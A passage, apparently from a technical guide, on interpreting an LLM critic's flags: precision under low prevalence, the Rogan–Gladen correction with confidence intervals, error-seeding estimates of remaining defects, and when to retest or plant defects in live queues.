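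Ranking the criteria by detection rate is enough for deciding where people should double-check the critic. Estimating how many defects remain in a batch of drafts requires the rates themselves, and the rates on natural defects are the better guide for this, despite their wide intervals. The false-positive rate needs the same comparison, using the real drafts that both readers found sound. A report should give both sets of results with their raw counts and explain how the natural defects were found, since a sample of customer complaints and a random sample can give very different rates for the same critic.

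## Using the rates to read and correct a critic's verdicts

Suppose a critic caught 88% of planted unsupported claims in testing and flagged 5% of clean drafts. When it flags a new draft for an unsupported claim, the chance that the flag is right also depends on how common unsupported claims are in the drafts it reads.

### What a single flag means

Take the critic from the earlier invented test, and suppose that 5% of real drafts break each of its three criteria. Of 2,000 drafts, 100 contain an unsupported claim and 1,900 don't. The critic flags 88 of the 100 and 95 of the 1,900, so only 88 of its 183 flags are right. This share is the critic's *precision*. With prevalence $\pi$, detection rate $D$ and false-positive rate $F$, it is

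$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

These are the results for all three criteria:

| Criterion | Detection / false positives | Right flags | False alarms | Precision | Defective drafts among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 88% / 5% | 88 | 95 | 48% | 12 of 1,817 (0.7%) |
| Completeness | 48% / 30% | 48 | 570 | 8% | 52 of 1,382 (3.8%) |
| Arithmetic | 80% / 2% | 80 | 38 | 68% | 20 of 1,882 (1.1%) |

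For the support criterion, a flag raises the chance of a defect from 5% to 48%, and a pass lowers it to 0.7%. For completeness, the chance is 8% after a flag and 3.8% after a pass, so an editor learns little from either verdict.

When defects are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. If the critic caught every unsupported claim, its precision on the support criterion would rise only from 48% to 51%. If it kept its detection rate and raised half as many false alarms, precision would rise to 65%.

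In Mohammadi's example from the customer-support test, three runs of the step judge flagged 1 of 100 clean runs when they decided by majority and 2 when any one flag was enough. The looser rule also caught a few more faults, but if 5% of real runs were faulty, it would lower precision from 82% to 70%.

Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right if 1% of clinical trajectories were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. Judging by the published rates, this judge appears to have been Gemma 3 27B, which raised about five false alarms on 193 clean trajectories. With so few false alarms, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is 1.1% to 5.9%, so the 25% could be anywhere from 13% to 44%.

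### Estimating the true defect rate

To calculate precision, the user needs to know the prevalence, which the critic's own flags can help to estimate. The share of drafts that it flags, $R$, is made up of right flags and false alarms:

$$R = \pi D + (1-\pi)F$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{R-F}{D-F}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose a critic flags 200 of 1,000 drafts, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The estimated defect rate is $(0.20-0.10)/(0.80-0.10)$, or about 14%. The 20% flag rate is higher because about 86 of the 200 flags are false alarms.

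Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the estimator to model judges. They estimate the share of correct answers instead of defective ones, which gives the mirror image of the same formula. They also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in all three measured rates. In the notation used here, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{R(1-R)}{n} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{D(1-D)}{m_D} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{F(1-F)}{m_F}}{(D-F)^2}$$

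where $n$ is the number of real drafts, $m_D$ the number of defective copies in the test and $m_F$ the number of clean drafts. If the test used 100 of each, the margin of error around the 14% is 8 points. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. Their full method gives 5% to 22%.

More than three quarters of the variance in this example comes from the false-positive rate. Running the critic on an unlimited number of real drafts would reduce the margin only from 8.2 points to 7.4. Testing more clean drafts is more useful, because most real drafts are clean and a small error in $F$ affects all of them. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot, with perhaps ten drafts of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. Under their rule, this test would use about 148 clean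 drafts and 52 defective ones, which would cut the margin to 7.2 points without adding any drafts.

In simulations with 1,000 answers to evaluate and 200 labelled ones for measuring the judge, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never did. Lee and colleagues also tested their method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes on which of two models gave the better response. There, their intervals contained the true rate between 95% and 99% of the time, but were 18 to 27 points wide.

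The Rogan–Gladen estimator suits planted-defect tests because it doesn't require defects to be as common in the test as in real work. Half the drafts may be defective in a test, compared with one in twenty in use. Lee and colleagues show that several other correction methods become biased when the two shares differ. The Rogan–Gladen estimator remains valid as long as the critic's detection and false-positive rates are the same in both settings. If those rates depend on something visible, such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the estimates for short and long drafts separately and then averaging them.

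When several items come from one source, the interval also has to account for that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a correction for GPT-5.4's judgements of whether two review items were similar. In testing, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate the interval, the researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, and each time they also drew new values for these two recognition rates from the range consistent with the test counts.

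Correcting the critic's verdicts isn't always better than having people label real drafts directly. In the example, if people labelled 200 random real drafts, the margin would be about 5 points, compared with 8 points if they used those 200 labels to test the critic. By Lee and colleagues' formula for large samples, a critic that correctly judges 90% of sound drafts and 90% of defective ones beats the same number of human labels only if between 17% and 83% of drafts are defective. None of the judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels. The correction makes more sense when a tester can use one test set for many batches of drafts.

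### When the correction fails

The 14% estimate assumes that the critic catches 80% of natural defects. If it catches only 45%, which can happen when planted defects are easier to catch than natural ones, the estimate becomes $(0.20-0.10)/(0.45-0.10)$, or 29%. An error in the false-positive rate can distort the estimate as much. If the critic flags 15% of sound real drafts instead of 10%, the estimate falls to 8%, and at 20% it falls to zero. The confidence interval doesn't account for either error, because it allows only for chance variation in the test.

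The correction also becomes unstable when the detection and false-positive rates are close together. Halving the gap between them roughly doubles the margin of error, and if they are equal, the formula divides by zero. Our critic's rates for completeness differ by only 18 points. If it flagged 35% of 1,000 real drafts, the estimated defect rate would be 28%, plus or minus 45 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found gaps this small in practice. When Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions, the gap between its rates was 38 points for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 9 for Gemma 3 12B, and the interval for the 9-point gap included zero. For biology, a comparison that used one set of rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one.

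Suppose 20% of writer A's drafts are defective and 29% of writer B's are. The critic catches 80% of A's defects but only 45% of B's, which are subtler, and it flags 10% of clean drafts from either writer. It flags 24% of A's drafts and 20% of B's overall. If a tester corrects both flag rates using 80% and 10%, the estimated defect rates are 20% for A, which is right, and 14% for B, so the worse writer looks better. To compare writers, the tester should measure the critic's rates on each one's drafts.

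Correcting each condition separately takes a lot of test drafts, because both sets of rates add uncertainty to the difference. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that an automatic scorer found a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two experimental conditions. Separate corrections reduced it to 3.2 points, with an interval from −15 to +20 points because each condition had only 48 labelled items. The method used to calculate this interval also allows for the chance that a scorer with no misses in the test will miss something later.

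If a critic flags fewer real drafts than its false-positive rate predicts, the estimate is negative. A slightly negative value can occur by chance when defects are rare, and the tester can report it as zero with the upper end of the interval. A strongly negative value means the measured false-positive rate is too high for these drafts.

If a critic is known to catch 80% of defects and flags none of 100 drafts, the true defect rate is probably below 5%. We can't set such a limit using a check that catches almost nothing, like the automated check on the order-taking chatbot, which flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no limit can be set whenever a check flags nothing, which is too strong as a general rule.

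Zhang and colleagues consider a check that flags 10% of conversations and catches about a fifth of defects. They calculate that 29% to 56% of conversations actually have the defect, depending on the check's exact detection and false-positive rates. They present this only as an illustration because they hadn't measured the false-positive rate.

### Estimating how many defects remain

If people check the critic's flags, the tester no longer needs the false-positive rate. Suppose they check all 200 flags in the main example and confirm 114. If the critic catches 80% of defective drafts, the batch contains about $114/0.8$, or 143, defective drafts. The estimate is still 14%, but its margin of error falls from 8 points to about 3. Checking the 200 flagged drafts gives a more precise estimate than checking 200 random ones, provided that the detection rate is right.

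Harlan Mills's error-seeding estimate for software uses the same reasoning, but the planted errors go into the program under inspection. If testers plant $S$ errors and find $v$ of them along with $n$ real ones, the estimated total number of real errors is

$$N = \frac{S\,n}{v}$$

Suppose testers plant 100 errors and find 80 of them, plus 20 real ones. They seem to find 80% of errors, so the program probably had about 25 real ones, and about five remain. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate confidence limits for such estimates. Here, a rough 95% interval for the total number of real errors runs from 20, the number already found, to about 31.

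The estimate assumes that testers are equally likely to find a planted error and a real one, as *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) states. If they found 80% of the planted errors but only half of the real ones, the program had 40 real errors and 20 remain. Planted errors can also interfere with real ones, for instance by accidentally correcting them.

Spreadsheet auditing tools are an extreme example of how detection rates for planted errors can overstate those for natural errors. In a study with 17 planted errors, the two best tools detected 80% and 84%. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reports a later test in which five students ran two tools on 44 spreadsheets containing 97 natural errors. Out of 970 opportunities, the students recorded five useful flags, a rate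 of about 0.5%. Someone who assumed that these tools caught 80% of errors would have estimated that the whole set contained about one error rather than 97.

The tools weren't the same ones as in the earlier study, and Aurigemma and Panko didn't test features such as maps of a spreadsheet's structure. But the errors also differed. Of the natural errors, 84% were planning errors, in which the student had the wrong idea before typing anything, and these may leave nothing unusual in the cell. People who inspected the spreadsheets without the tools found 56% of the natural errors, which is similar to the share people find of planted ones. Planted errors can therefore give a realistic detection rate for one kind of checker but a misleading rate for another.

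Even a correct count of the remaining defects doesn't show how much harm they will do. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) points out that working out a user's risk from a count also requires knowing how people use the software, which is hard to estimate. The same applies to drafts, since one wrong dose in a leaflet that thousands of people read matters more than five in notes that nobody opens.

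### Deciding what to do with each criterion

A tester can let the critic decide, send its flags to a person, or replace the critic with a program. It helps to consider flags and passes separately, because one may be trustworthy when the other isn't.

We can mostly trust our invented critic when it passes a draft on arithmetic, since only 1.1% of those drafts have a wrong calculation. But about a third of its flags are false alarms. These do little harm if a flag only makes the writing model redo a calculation, so nobody needs to review the flags in that case. Someone should check a flag before it causes an expensive draft to be thrown away.

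On the support criterion, a person should check the critic's flags. They would check about two flags for each unsupported claim they confirm, whereas they would have to read 20 random drafts to find one. They would still miss the 12 defective drafts that the critic passed. If a missed claim could do serious harm, they should also read some of the drafts the critic passed, or all of them if the potential harm is great enough.

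On completeness, reviewers would check 13 flags for each real omission and miss 52 of the 100 incomplete drafts, so the critic isn't worth using for this criterion in its current form. If the required points are fixed fields or phrases, a program can search for them. Otherwise, the tester can try a critic that checks each required fact separately, and have a person review completeness until that critic has been tested.

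A critic that misses most defects may still be useful in a limited role. Zhang and colleagues recommend using automated judges as a cheap, constant check for known problems that have returned, while people do the main review. This works for problems the critic has reliably caught in testing, as long as nobody treats a pass as evidence that the draft is sound.

Programs are best for criteria with exact rules, such as whether a column adds up or an agent looked at a required record, but they can miss entire kinds of faults. Mohammadi's rule-based checker caught all 200 faults of four kinds and none of the 100 faults of two other kinds. Mohammadi later wrote a rule requiring the steps to come in a fixed order, which caught all 50 repeated lookups and flagged no clean scripted runs.

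But when a language model played the agent, the new rule flagged 27 of 47 runs that the original checker had passed. Some of these flags may be right, because the original checker couldn't detect that kind of fault. Others may be false positives, where the model took a different but acceptable route. So a program needs a false-positive test on natural drafts as much as a critic does.

A single criterion can also need more than one method. In Ghafouri's health-record test, the program and the judges tended to miss different faults, but together the program, the majority of judges and the benchmark's own grader caught every planted fault. Rejecting a draft when any method flags it raises the detection rate but also combines the methods' false alarms, so the tester should measure the false-positive rate of the combined methods.

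### When to repeat the test

The rates can go out of date even if nobody changes the critic. After the software update in Mohammadi's customer-support test, the reply-only judge flagged 23 of 100 clean runs instead of 33. The step judge used the same model, but it gave the same verdict as before on 392 of 400 runs. The effect of an update on one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on another.

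Old rates can make a change in the critic look like a change in the drafts. Suppose an update raises a critic's false-positive rate from 10% to 15%, while its detection rate stays at 80% and 14% of drafts are still defective. The critic now flags about 24% of drafts. A tester who corrects that figure with the old rates gets a defect rate of 20% and may conclude that the writers have become careless.

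After any change to the critic's model, its software, the prompt or the rubric, the tester can start quickly by running the critic on a fixed set of old drafts and comparing each verdict with the earlier one. If many verdicts have changed, the critic needs a full test. The tester also needs new test drafts when the writing model changes or the critic starts reading a different kind of document, because the old drafts can't show whether the critic does worse on the new ones.

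Planting defects in live work can reveal problems with the critic between full tests, as artificial events did for radar operators. The tester adds defective copies to the critic's normal queue, along with some clean drafts to measure false alarms. The copies should look like the surrounding work and go through the same software. If people review the critic's flags, the tester can also check whether they confirm or dismiss the planted defects.

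Suppose the critic normally catches 80% of planted defects on a criterion, and the tester hides 20 in its queue each week. A reasonable rule is to investigate whenever it catches 12 or fewer. If the detection rate hasn't changed, this rule would still trigger an investigation in about 3% of weeks. If the rate fell to 50%, the chance of triggering one in a given week would be 87%. If it fell only to 70%, the chance would be 23%, so the tester should also look at totals over several weeks.

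The tester must record every planted defect and remove the copies containing them before anyone publishes or acts on those copies. In a medical system, that means keeping the copies away from real patient records and orders. The tester must also exclude them from the counts used to estimate the real defect rate. The tester should replace them regularly, especially if developers use live drafts to train or adjust the critic, because it could learn to recognise old planted defects without getting better at finding new ones.
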